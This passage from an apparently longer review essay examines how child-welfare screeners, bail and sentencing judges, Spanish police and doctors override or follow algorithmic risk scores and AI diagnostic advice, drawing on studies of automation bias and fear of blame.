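Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, records about 15,000 calls a year to its child-maltreatment hotline, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and cannot investigate them all. Call screeners decide which calls to "screen in", meaning that a social worker will visit the family. Unnecessary visits burden families, but a child can die if no one visits when they should.

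Since August 2016, screeners have also seen a score from 1 to 20 for most calls, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from public records such as earlier welfare cases, criminal history and behavioural-health treatment. The tool predicts each child's chance of removal from the home and chance of another call to the hotline, and screeners see the highest score that any child gets on either prediction. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", but screeners can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

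Some time after the launch, a technical fault was discovered. Database queries had returned zeros for items that were not zero, so the tool might have scored a parent with a long record as if they had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Most were equal or close, but some were far apart.

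The fault created a natural experiment. Suppose screeners saw a score of 13 for two families, but one family's score should have been 19. Screeners who relied only on the score would investigate such families equally often. If they investigated the underestimated families more often, they must have used information other than the score. Researchers could not ethically set this up on purpose, because they would have to show screeners wrong scores for real children.

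| Score on the screen | Recalculated score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | Higher | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" label | All calls with the label | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Too low for the label | 57% |

Screeners were especially good at catching scores that were too low. Among families that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The visits suggest these families did need attention. In the 11-to-15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others.

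Screeners were less good at catching scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they investigated overestimated families about as often as families with correct scores. At the top, they declined to investigate 43% of the calls with a wrong mandatory label. They declined 34% of all labelled calls, including the wrong ones, so their rate for correctly labelled calls must have been at least 9 percentage points lower than for wrongly labelled ones. They still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled families, though some would have been investigated without the tool, since the county investigated about 45% of all the calls in the study.

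### What the screeners knew

The fault arose between the database and the score, so the records themselves were intact and screeners could open them. A screener who looked up a family would find the history that the tool had read as zero. Screeners had also taken the call or read what the caller said. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, so they were used to reading raw records. The researchers leave open whether people hired later, who have always worked with a score, would do as well.

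Wrong scores were much easier to spot in Allegheny, where the evidence was on file, than they were for the Zurich participants, who had no information about a pupil beyond what the model was given.

The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the tool should have displayed, whatever later happened to the child. The screeners caught many errors in the data entered into the model. But a model with perfect data will still misjudge some families, and the comparison doesn't show whether screeners catch those mistakes.

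The screeners' behaviour changed when the tool arrived, which suggests that they did not resist wrong scores simply because they ignored it. The overall share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45%, but the share among families whose recalculated score called for the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool.

The same families got a visit about equally often whether the tool displayed a high score or a low one, so it is hard to see how the displayed score produced the rise. Perhaps screeners learned from the tool which kinds of history to look for, or opened the records more often because of it. People who judged defendants before seeing a model's prediction seem to have learned from the predictions in a similar way.

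The county had no comparison group in which the tool decided alone, but we can work out part of what would have happened. If the mandatory label had been binding, every family wrongly given it would have received a visit. Screeners used their discretion to spare 43% of these families, so on these calls discretion reduced reliance on bad advice, contrary to the causal claim. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe a key reason was that screeners had access to both the calls and the original records, though they could not test this by varying any feature of the arrangement. They also wonder whether showing screeners the inputs to each score would have exposed the fault or convinced screeners that they no longer needed to check the records.

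### Testing whether college advisers add information

Researchers can rarely compare the score people saw with a corrected one. Schechtman and colleagues studied advisers at Georgia State University who met students in person, and had to look indirectly for signs that the advisers knew something the score left out.

The advisers recorded 5,269 meetings with students and, for each one, ticked what they had done on a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a class schedule or suggesting career counselling. Suppose an adviser sends only one of two students to career counselling, although both have the same school grades, test scores and family income in the university's data. If advisers choose between such students without further knowledge, and the counselling has no effect, knowing who went should not help predict who stays at university or gets good grades. Schechtman and colleagues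 tested for this kind of link between interventions and student outcomes, and found one for five interventions.

With 20 interventions and the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one such result for any single outcome, so five is encouraging. But a link could also arise without any expertise. If career counselling helps everyone, an adviser who assigns it by coin toss will still produce better outcomes among those who get it. Predictions avoid this problem because forecasting that a student will drop out doesn't usually change whether the student does. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on past interventions alone can't establish that advisers targeted them expertly, so they also read the advisers' 1,888 written comments, which mention matters such as money troubles that the university's data did not cover.

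The advisers' students did better than a randomly chosen control group, with grades 0.16 points higher after four years and a graduation rate 7% higher after six. These gains are evidence for the advising programme as a whole, which also included regular reviews of each student's degree plan. Theirs was the only one of the eleven institutions in the trial with significant gains. The risk scores that the advisers saw no longer exist, so nobody knows how often the advisers overrode one, or whether the students were better off when they did.

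### Bail judges: a tenth beat the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the value of overrides more directly. They studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Under the law, these judges were to release most defendants before trial while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention.

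The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases, and judges overrode 54% of these recommendations. They overrode only 12% of recommendations to release, but those recommendations were so common that they accounted for slightly more than half of all overrides. Judges did take notice of the advice, as the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

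Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 defendants out of 100, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the 80 with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. Counting misconduct among released defendants would be an unfair test of the overrides, because a lenient judge releases more people than the algorithm recommends, some of them riskier, and may do so deliberately.

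Some of those 80 were in jail, so nobody could see how they would have behaved if released. The court's rota assigns cases to judges almost at random, so different judges see similar defendants, and the most lenient judges release some whom others would detain. The researchers compare how released defendants behaved across judges, then extrapolate the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate how all defendants below a given risk score would have behaved.

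At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The result depends on the trend across judges continuing as far as the researchers extend it. Without assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who do worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The estimates for individual judges are also too noisy to identify the top tenth reliably. But several other ways of extending the trend gave similar results, which makes the overall finding more credible.

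The better judges had no more information than the others. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. The report included details the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless or whether a court officer had noted signs of mental illness. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

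The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to irrelevant news. After a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more of the low-risk defendants they saw next, with no detectable fall in the misconduct rate. The two groups did not differ in experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Most of these judges erred by overriding the algorithm in the wrong cases, as the Zurich participants did, rather than by over-relying on it. The top tenth are a reason not to take the right to override away from everyone, but a court would have to identify them before it could limit the right to them.

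### What an override rate can show

The better and weaker judges in this city overrode the algorithm about equally often, so an auditor could not have identified the better ones from override rates alone. Both groups also overrode it for defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose that an algorithm's yes-or-no advice is wrong in a share q of cases. An official overrides a share a of the wrong advice and a share b of the right advice. Then

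override rate = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Each override of wrong advice corrects an error and each override of right advice creates one, so

share of wrong final decisions = q·(1 − a) + (1 − q)·b

If the advice is wrong in 10% of cases, officials with the same override rate can get very different results.

| Official | Overrides of wrong advice (a) | Overrides of right advice (b) | Override rate | Wrong final decisions |
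|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Spots every error | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Overrides at random | 10% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Misses every error | 0% | 11.1% | 10% | 20% |

A low override rate limits how many errors officials can correct. An official who overrides 2% of the advice can correct errors in at most 2% of cases, so if 10% of the advice is wrong, at least four fifths of the errors remain. But if only 2% of the advice is wrong, the same official may be correcting every error. To show over-reliance, a researcher needs evidence on how good the advice was in the cases officials did not override, and on whether they could have recognized the bad advice.

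The formula also takes for granted that everyone agrees on what a wrong decision is. In sentencing, they may not.

### Virginia judges and young offenders

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies, so that judges would send fewer low-risk offenders to jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the scores influenced judges. Offenders just inside the low-risk range, who were recommended for an alternative to jail or prison, were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just outside it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

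The scores led to shorter sentences for low-risk offenders and longer ones for high-risk offenders, but they did not reduce the number of people incarcerated. There was also no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over the years.

How judges treated young defendants explains much of this. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores. Judges have long regarded youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider a teenager less to blame than an adult for the same crime. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the scores raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

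When a judge is lenient with a 19-year-old whom the tool rates as high risk, the decision counts as an error if the only aim is to prevent crime. But the judge may have predicted the risk accurately and decided that the defendant's age mattered more. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that if judges had followed the tool strictly, there would have been less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young defendants.

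Different aims can't justify every pattern of overrides. Racial disparities did not detectably change across Virginia, but they grew in the courts where the scores had most influence, partly because judges there were more often lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. An earlier Kentucky study by Alex Albright, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny, by contrast, screeners were about equally willing to follow the highest scores for Black and white children.

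### Following advice without believing it

Officials may also follow a recommendation they think is mistaken. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models an official who suffers more from an error if it went against the algorithm's advice. A judge who releases a defendant and is proved wrong will find the decision harder to defend if the file contains a recommendation to detain.

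Let p be the judge's own estimate, after reading the recommendation, of the chance that the defendant will commit a crime or disappear if released. Detaining someone who would have behaved costs C_d, and releasing someone who misbehaves costs C_r. The judge releases the defendant if the expected cost of doing so is no higher than that of detention:

p·C_r ≤ (1 − p)·C_d

Rearranging gives the highest risk at which the judge will still release someone:

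p ≤ C_d / (C_d + C_r)

Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention, and that a bad outcome after an override costs the judge an additional B in criticism or trouble. Releasing someone who misbehaves then costs C_r + B, and the limit falls to

p ≤ C_d / (C_d + C_r + B)

With C_d = 1 and C_r = 3, a judge who does not fear blame releases anyone with a risk of up to 25%. If B is 2, the limit drops to about 17%, so she detains a defendant whose risk she puts at 20%, although she would prefer release if she did not fear blame. She does this because of that fear, not because she overestimates the algorithm's accuracy. Her 20% estimate already takes into account the recommendation and anything she knows that the algorithm doesn't.

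Fear of blame from audits or the press can make a judge reluctant to override a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive this reluctance from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. If the judge treats the recommended action as the point of reference, a bad result after departing from it feels like a loss, even if nobody else looks at the file. To reduce the harm, they suggest that an algorithm should less often give the recommendation that judges are reluctant to override, and sometimes give none when it is unsure.

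Fear of blame could also explain the strong form of automation bias, where people notice evidence against the advice but follow the advice anyway. If so, training them to spot errors would do little good.

### Kentucky's recommendation without new information

To test such a model empirically, a researcher has to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information it carries. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a case in Kentucky where a recommendation carried almost no new information.

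Kentucky's courts scored defendants with a twelve-question checklist. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a previous felony conviction added 1 (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). A score of up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. A court officer described each case to a judge by phone and could mention the risk level. The judge then decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

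In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges require no money from defendants with a low or moderate risk level. It left the scoring unchanged and recommended nothing for high-risk defendants. A judge who already knew a defendant's risk level learned nothing more about the defendant from the recommendation, so the law should have had no effect on that judge if recommendations work only by informing people.

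Decisions to require no money rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the high-risk group. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and this could explain part of the rise. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, she concludes that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

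She also looked at defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk. Lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright thinks the recommendation protected judges from some of the blame for a bad release. When a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the judge's mistake, but nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well, so judges lean towards harshness. Once the legislature has recommended leniency, it shares the blame. In the formula above, the harm to the judge from a visible mistake, C_r, might fall from 3 to 2, which would raise the highest risk at which the judge releases a defendant from 25% to 33%.

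The results fit this account well but don't prove it, because the recommendation came from a law and some judges may have followed it out of respect for the legislature. Either way, the judges changed their decisions without learning anything new about the defendants.

Virginia introduced risk scores for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for the most dangerous, but sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores similarly served as a "political shield" for judges who wanted to be lenient but feared bad press.

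Kentucky judges often overrode the recommendations, even though following them offered cover. Before the law, judges required no money bail in about 32% of cases, although 90% of defendants were low or moderate risk. A 50% increase would bring that to roughly 48%, so judges still rejected about half of the recommendations. To do so, they only had to give the officer a reason, such as "flight risk".

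Whether fear of blame makes decisions more or less accurate depends on the quality of the advice. In Kentucky, judges became less overcautious when they received a recommendation, and fear of blame had probably contributed to their caution. The same fear would also lead judges to follow a bad recommendation, which would look the same as misplaced trust in the algorithm.

### VioGén: police officers who rarely change the score

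Spain's VioGén system has helped police protect women from violent partners and former partners since 2007. An officer asks the woman questions, such as whether the man used a weapon or has shown controlling behaviour, and enters the answers into software that rates her risk of further violence. A woman with a low rating may get an occasional discreet check, while one with the highest may get an alarm button or a guard at her home.

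AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers can raise the score by hand if they think the risk is higher, but mentions no power to lower it. An upward-only rule would let officers correct underestimates of risk, the more dangerous kind of error, but not withdraw protection that the software had recommended.

Spanish police officers rarely change the risk score given by VioGén. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic score in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch. Ten years later, Spanish officials gave the same figure to *The New York Times* for an investigation that The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The consultancy Eticas repeats the figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. All three sources may be reporting the same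 old measurement, so it is hard to tell whether officers' behaviour has changed since 2014.

Eticas infers that Spain has in practice left the decision to an algorithm, but the 95% figure alone doesn't establish this. Officers may have kept most scores because most scores were reasonable. They also use judgment earlier, when they turn a frightened person's account into answers on a form. An officer who ticks "controlling behaviour" after an ambiguous reply has influenced the score without overriding it.

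Current or former partners killed at least 247 women after VioGén had assessed them. A judicial review of 98 such killings found that the software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. About 8% of women rated at negligible risk later reported further harm, as did 14% of those rated at low risk.

These figures are terrible, but they don't show that the score was useless. The women rated negligible or low made up 56% of the killings in the review, whereas about 85% of the women with active cases in late 2024 had ratings near the bottom of the scale. Taken at face value, this means that a woman with a higher rating was about four times as likely to be killed:

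(43 / 15) / (55 / 85) ≈ 4.4

The comparison is rough, because the killings and the active cases come from different years and the highest-rated women also had the most protection. When a tool puts 85% of people in its lowest groups, many of the worst outcomes will occur in those groups even if it ranks people fairly well. The deaths show that a low rating did not guarantee safety. Whether officers over-relied on the ratings depends on the information they had when they left the score unchanged.

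The outside audit offers some evidence that officers had information the software missed. Eticas worked without access to the software's internals, after the Spanish interior ministry did not take up several offers of a free and confidential audit. According to elDiario.es' *Victims denounce failures in VioGén, the algorithm against gender violence* (2022), the auditors concluded that the system underestimated psychological violence and that its rigid questions left women no room to explain. If so, an officer who listened to a woman describe months of threats often had the kind of information that helped screeners in Allegheny. It would be surprising if that information justified changing the score in only one case out of twenty.

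This is the best argument that officers relied too much on VioGén, though it is circumstantial. Of the women Eticas and its partner organisation interviewed, 80% reported problems with the system and only 35% knew their score. Those who didn't know it must have found it hard to ask an officer to reconsider it. Fear of blame may also have discouraged officers from raising scores. An officer who leaves a low score unchanged can point to the software if the woman is attacked, while raising it commits colleagues to extra patrols. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation in Spain.

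Spain's government announced a replacement, VioGén 2, in January 2025. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the new software can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, and officers must enter more information about her. Agencies can share information more easily, and some women get a personal protection plan. Officials described the changes as a long-planned update and said the old system had helped overstretched police forces reduce repeat attacks. Victoria Rosell, a judge and former government delegate on gender violence, wanted the software to draw on health and education records as well.

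Most of these changes aim to improve the score rather than the officers' review of it. Removing the "no risk" rating prevents one dangerous error without relying on anyone to notice it. Asking for more information may give the software some facts that only the officer used to know, which would leave officers with fewer good reasons to change the score. If they now keep even more than 95% of the scores, the software may have improved or they may be checking it less. To find out which, the interior ministry would have to compare women whose scores officers raised with similar women whose scores they left alone, and allow for the extra protection that a higher score brings.

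## Doctors who make the final diagnosis with AI advice

In experiments on diagnosis, wrong AI advice misled many of the doctors. They also ignored a lot of good advice, sometimes with worse results. Doctors should be better placed to catch an AI's mistakes than most people in the earlier experiments, because they have years of training, often know things about a patient that the AI doesn't, and usually bear legal responsibility for the diagnosis. Researchers can plant wrong advice in old or invented cases without endangering anyone, which they couldn't do with real calls to a child-protection hotline.

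### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists also saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

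| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Someone who copied every AI suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. The figures in the table imply overall scores of roughly 62%, 64% and 71% for the three groups. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than copying, by about one percentage point.

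The falls overstate the harm from wrong advice because they are measured against right advice rather than no advice, so part of each fall comes from losing a helpful hint. An error rate of 30% is also high for a medical product, and nobody knows whether doctors would be more or less alert to errors that occurred once in a hundred cases.

A later mammography study recorded where radiologists looked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had failed to flag the cancer. They also looked at these images less thoroughly, with fewer and shorter fixations. This fits the weak form of automation bias, in which people don't look at the contrary evidence and so can't apply their expertise to it.

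The effect may not depend on the AI label. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made people less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied the errors a real AI system makes, without planting any. They had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays from 324 former patients of Stanford's hospitals. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray and the AI's predictions, the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, and all three.

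The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. It estimated the probability that the patient had each possible abnormality. The researchers treated the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer, so "accuracy" means agreement with those five. On the two broad abnormalities in the main analysis, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists.

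When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probability estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

On average, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI's prediction was close to zero, meaning that the abnormality was almost certainly absent, but less accurate when the prediction fell in the middle of the scale. Predictions also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

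Extra information can't harm someone who uses it correctly, since they can always give it no weight. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the mistakes in how radiologists combined the prediction with what they already knew. They used this equation, in which the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p):

log(final odds) = b·log(evidence from the AI) + d·log(own odds)

The "evidence from the AI" is the factor by which its prediction should change the odds. Someone who updates correctly gives full weight to the AI's evidence (b = 1) and to their own (d = 1), and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and their own nearly full weight.

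The other mistake is to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist's own estimate already reflects much of the information behind the AI's prediction. The version of the equation that best fitted the data was the one in which radiologists ignore this overlap.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%. The AI also predicts 30%, because of the same shadow. If it has picked up nothing else, the right answer is still 30%. But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so a radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence will revise her estimate upwards. The factor is

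(0.3 / 0.7) / (0.1 / 0.9) = 3.86

At full weight, this would take her from 30% to 62%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated,

log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(3.86) + 0.88 × log(0.43) = 0.35 − 0.75 = −0.40

which is a probability of 40%. She and the AI agreed on 30%, and seeing its prediction moved her away from the right answer. Giving the AI too little weight actually limited the damage.

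In other cases, the radiologist gives the AI's prediction too little weight. Suppose instead that the AI predicts 2% because of features she overlooked. If this evidence is independent of hers, her estimate should drop from 30% to 7%, but with the estimated weights it drops only to 23%. The same radiologist can therefore over-rely on a prediction that repeats what she has seen and under-rely on one that adds new information. The correlation r in the best-weight formula from the first section represents this overlap between her information and the AI's.

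The real radiologists behaved as the example suggests. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities when they saw it than when they didn't, though correct updating would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the readings by the mistake that ignoring the overlap should produce.

| Expected result of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error after seeing the AI's prediction |
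|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but no further than it should | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Errors are measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to about +0.002, which is why the predictions seemed to have no effect on average.

Fear of blame is another possible explanation, as it was for the judges. A radiologist who might be sued for missing a disease could let the AI raise her estimate but never lower it. Agarwal and colleagues reject this explanation, because radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI's prediction was close to zero.

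The explanation based on overlap is less certain than the results it explains, because the researchers had not registered the model in advance and it assumes that the probabilities radiologists gave without the AI capture all the information the radiologists and the AI had in common. The finding that uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate does not depend on this assumption, since it comes directly from the randomised comparison. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same mistake mathematically and shows that whether AI help improves or impairs decisions depends on how much the human's and the AI's knowledge overlap and how capable the AI is.

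### Which cases to give to the AI, the doctor or both

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate who should handle each case, given the AI's prediction. They counted $10 for a radiologist's time and nothing for the AI's. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. Even if it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in only about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists took correct account of the AI's prediction, many more cases should go to a radiologist who sees it.

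Nobody has tested this arrangement with real doctors. It might work less well in practice, because radiologists who know that the AI has already handled the clear cases may judge the remaining ones differently.

Two of the researchers and a third economist then tested such arrangements in an online fact-checking experiment (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*). They conclude that the AI should decide the cases where it is confident, and that people should decide the uncertain ones after seeing its prediction. But showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases. People gave the AI too little weight mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy, and they put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

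Both papers conclude that an AI should decide clear cases alone. They differ on whether people should see its prediction in the remaining cases. Seeing it had little effect on fact-checkers but made radiologists less accurate. The radiology result is more relevant to hospitals, though it comes from a single AI system that reads only images.

### Planted errors in a language model's answers

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, registered as *Trust or Verify?*, with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished.

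Half of the doctors got the model's six recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis.

| | Unchanged recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
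| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

If the groups did equally well on the three patients without planted errors, the whole difference comes from the other three, where the reasoning score would have been about 28 points lower. That is a large drop, given that the doctors didn't have to read the advice. Only about 70% in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

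As with the mammograms, the trial compared flawed advice with good advice. No group worked without the model, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors who got flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. It also had no untrained doctors, so it doesn't show whether training reduced the effect of flawed advice, though training did not eliminate it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Seventy-two doctors with AI training judged six cases, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating was the average verdict of three language models from other families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage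 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The warnings identified recommendations that were likely to be wrong, which doctors had trouble doing for themselves. They will help less in practice if the models that supply the rating tend to make the same mistakes as the model they are checking. Planted errors avoid this problem because the other models were unlikely to make the same ones.

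ChatGPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. A better model gives wrong advice less often, but we can't infer from this how doctors will respond when its advice is wrong. They may check its advice less if they see fewer errors.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Many medical AI systems now show sources with their answers so that doctors can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, CORA, on 46 doctors who treat skin conditions. CORA uses the language model Llama-4 Scout and looks up passages in guidelines and a textbook before it answers.

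Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, and judged whether each passage supported that answer. They could then keep or change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

| Doctor's view of the cited passages | Own answer wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | Own answer right, CORA wrong: gave up the right answer |
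|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

Overall, these doctors followed the advice 64% of the time when it was right and 35% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But they lost most of this ability when they thought a passage supported the wrong answer. A passage could be about the right disease or drug without settling the question.

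The figures in the second column are uncertain because they come from only 48 decisions. The citations also may not be the cause. Doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found the answer convincing may have rated the passages more generously. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the quality of the citations, as Chanda and colleagues recommend.

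Doctors made more errors by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. They rejected CORA's right answer in 61 cases after answering wrongly themselves, and gave up their own right answer in 17 cases when CORA was wrong. The counts imply that CORA was right on 87.5% of the questions, so the doctors would have scored about 5 points higher by always copying it. They would have scored 94% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or CORA had it.

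Counting how often doctors agree with wrong AI advice can exaggerate over-reliance, because they may have been wrong without it too. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake in 93 of the 120 (77.5%), but in 81 of those 93 cases, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Pathologists switched from a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in the other 12 cases, and they corrected their own mistakes in 477.

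On the cases that the AI got wrong, at most 39 of the pathologists' 120 unassisted diagnoses can have been right, so by switching on 12 they gave up at least 31% of their right diagnoses. Human and AI errors also overlapped strongly in this trial. Without the AI, pathologists were wrong on at least 68% of the cases that it got wrong, but on no more than 18% of all cases. A person who checks an AI's advice will catch few of its errors if both tend to get the same cases wrong.

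### Good advice that doctors did not use

The best-known trial of doctors using a language model found hardly any benefit. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

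Some of this gap is probably under-reliance, but some may arise because doctors who phrase their own questions get weaker answers from the AI than researchers who carefully prepare theirs.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials with more favourable results. In one, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the other, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI advice improved diagnosis whether doctors got the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. The doctors did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

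### When expertise protected doctors

The clearest case of protection against over-reliance comes from brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 scans, reading each scan once with an AI's marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked something harmless.

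| Experience | Rated harmless scans unremarkable without AI | Rated them unremarkable with the AI's false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

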